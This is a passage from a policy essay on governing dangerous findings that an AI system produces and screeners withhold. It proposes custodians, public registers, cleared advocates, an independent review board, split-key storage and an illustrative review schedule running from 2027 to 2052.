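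Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote the second proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. A developer can let people use a tool through an online interface without giving them the model itself. The developer can then monitor users and withdraw their access, whereas nobody can retract a model that is fully public. In one of the case studies, a foundation keeps new datasets private for a limited time, but it does so to let their creators publish first or apply for patents.

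The same idea could work for the withheld method. Defenders could send a proposed treatment or detector to the custodian, whose staff would test it against the method and return only the result. Bloomfield and colleagues describe similar secure research environments for data, where researchers send in their code and staff check the output. Such services need permanent funding, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that hosting and checking users are expensive.

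RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering a dangerous written answer. Researchers assess a project before it starts, early in the work and at the end. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from one to five, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest likelihood score can cover both 0.01 percent and 1 percent. For a method that could kill millions, that hundredfold difference could decide the case, so reviewers should estimate the expected harm directly.

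All three frameworks could add a review date for each restriction without changing much else. RAND's would need someone to take responsibility after the project ends, because by then the researchers may have moved on.

The company could also reveal only that a dangerous finding exists. The botulinum papers warned doctors about a new toxin but withheld its sequence. With a general method, though, knowing that it exists may be a large part of the discovery, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

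### Arguing for release of something nobody has heard of

People can't appeal against the secrecy of a finding they don't know exists. A public register would help by listing each withheld finding under a random number, with the year, the next review date and the body responsible. A hash commitment could later prove that nobody had altered the file.

The register should not name a finding's subject if that would show attackers where to search. Even "biology" may be too specific if the company has only one withheld item and specialises in one area of biology. An independent office could combine items from many companies and publish only totals for any subject with fewer than, say, ten items. Atanda and colleagues suggest a weaker form of openness, in which institutions keep internal logs of their decisions and consider publishing overall figures. Such figures could reveal a growing number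 of withheld findings or repeated missed reviews, but not whether a particular item deserves secrecy.

Someone with access to the answer therefore has to argue for the public. The law could appoint two cleared advocates for fixed terms, with their own budget and the right to order rediscovery tests. They would make the best case for releasing each item in whole or in part, and appeal if they lost. One should understand the science, and the other should represent the people secrecy could harm.

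Advocates who work with secrets for years may become as cautious as the people who keep them. Fixed terms would help, as would publishing how often advocates argue for release and how often they win. Each advocate is also another person who could leak a finding, which is a reason to appoint two rather than 20.

The company shouldn't decide the case, because it might want secrecy to protect a product or avoid a lawsuit, or publication to show off its system. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the most striking thing about the Mythos decision was how much everyone depended on a few private actors who "aren't accountable to the public".

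RAND's framework leaves the final decision with the organisation that did the research. Bloomfield and colleagues make a better proposal for pathogen data, in which an independent board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics decides and a separate body hears appeals. They want a decision-maker that is neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them. A similar board could decide on withheld AI findings after hearing arguments from the company, the advocates and government security experts.

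The board also needs deadlines with consequences, or it may build up a backlog like ISCAP's. If the board misses a deadline, the case should move to a reserve panel, with a public notice that the board failed to decide. If the company caused the delay, it should pay for the panel.

### Custody, theft and deletion

A company may close while its withheld findings are still dangerous. If it goes bankrupt, its files could pass to creditors or a buyer, and the staff who know which files are dangerous may leave. The law should exclude withheld findings from any sale and send them to a custodian that already has a copy, its own funding and a named successor. Microsoft made similar arrangements for its DNA screening data.

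Governments can lose secrets too. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believe came from the National Security Agency. Attackers used some of the leaked code in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Nolan describes as among the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. One of RAND's expert advisers warned that it is very hard to control information after giving it to the government, even if only people with a need to know are supposed to see it.

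A 2 percent chance each year that the method is stolen would add up to about a 40 percent chance over 25 years. If theft is more likely each year than rediscovery, attackers are most likely to get the method from the company's own archive.

A custodian can reduce the risk by encrypting the file and dividing the key among five institutions so that any three can open it. A thief would then have to steal from three of them, and the file could still be opened if two failed. The institutions should be in different places and have different managers, since a single careless contractor could otherwise expose several parts of the key.

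Deleting a finding removes the risk that someone will steal it from the archive, but it also destroys the material defenders would need and the evidence that the secrecy was justified. Deletion makes most sense when rediscovery looks very unlikely and no useful defence seems possible. If others are likely to find the method soon, defenders will need the file. A compromise is to delete the practical instructions but keep a short description that would let an expert recognise the method if it appeared elsewhere.

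Destroying the file doesn't erase the method from the AI model that produced it. Another user might ask the same question, or someone might steal the model and ask it without screening. The company would have to change the model, test whether it still gives the answer, and repeat the test on later models. People who read the answer will also remember some of it.

Neither deletion nor publication can be undone, so the same board should approve both. Otherwise a company could destroy the proof that its system had given dangerous answers and call this a safety measure.

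### A schedule for one withheld answer

Suppose the screeners withhold the answer on 1 March 2027, under a law that has already created the board, the reserve panel, the advocates and the custodian. In the illustrative schedule below, the first full review comes after two years because AI is changing quickly, and later reviews are five years apart to limit how many people read the answer.

| Deadline | Decision | Who decides | Who must prove what | If the deadline passes |
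|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Whether to ask for longer secrecy | The company | The company describes a plausible route to mass harm and gives the custodian a copy | The custodian takes every copy and sends the case to the board |
| 15 June 2027 | Whether the answer is dangerous enough to withhold | The board | The company shows that the method would probably work and that existing defences are inadequate | The reserve panel decides within 30 days |
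| 15 September 2027 | What defenders and the public may learn | The board | The company justifies each defensive detail it wants to withhold | Vetted defenders get access through the custodian |
| 15 March 2029 | Whether to continue the secrecy | The board | The company shows with new tests that the danger remains; the advocates must show that publishing the method would add little harm | The company loses its copies, and the reserve panel decides within 30 days |
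| 15 March 2032, then every five years | The same | Board members who did not make the previous decision | The same | The same |
| 15 March 2052 | Whether to keep, publish or delete the answer | A new panel appointed by the legislature | Each side makes its case again without relying on earlier rulings | The answer stays closed, and the custodian reports the failure to the legislature in public |

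The burden of proof depends on what is at stake. In June 2027 the company has to justify secrecy, and if it can't, the user gets the answer. Once the board has found that the method is dangerous, anyone who wants to publish it must show that doing so would add little harm. The company must still justify keeping its copies. If neither side succeeds in 2029, the method stays secret, but only the custodian holds it.

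The board should bring its next review forward to within 30 days of a theft, an attack, a publication that describes much of the method, a new defence, or a test in which a public model finds the method. The custodian runs the tests every year, so the board doesn't have to wait for a scheduled review to learn that the situation has changed.

In March 2029, public models fail every test and the board keeps the method secret. By 2032 the experts' best estimates are 0.05 for *r* and 0.1 for *g*, which would put the added harm of release at 128 percent of its original level. The board still withholds the method but lets more hospitals and equipment makers work on defences through the custodian.

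In August 2034, a model that anyone can download reproduces most of the method. The board meets within 30 days. Attackers may now be able to find the method too, but publishing it would still save them from searching and confirm which version works. The board therefore publishes a warning and the defensive measures, gives vetted researchers full access and keeps the instructions secret.

By the March 2042 review, hospitals stock an effective treatment and two independent papers have described the method. The advocates show that publishing the answer would tell attackers almost nothing new, while scientists could use it to check whether the treatment covers every variant. The board publishes the answer 15 years after the screeners withheld it, with the record of each earlier decision and the test results behind it.
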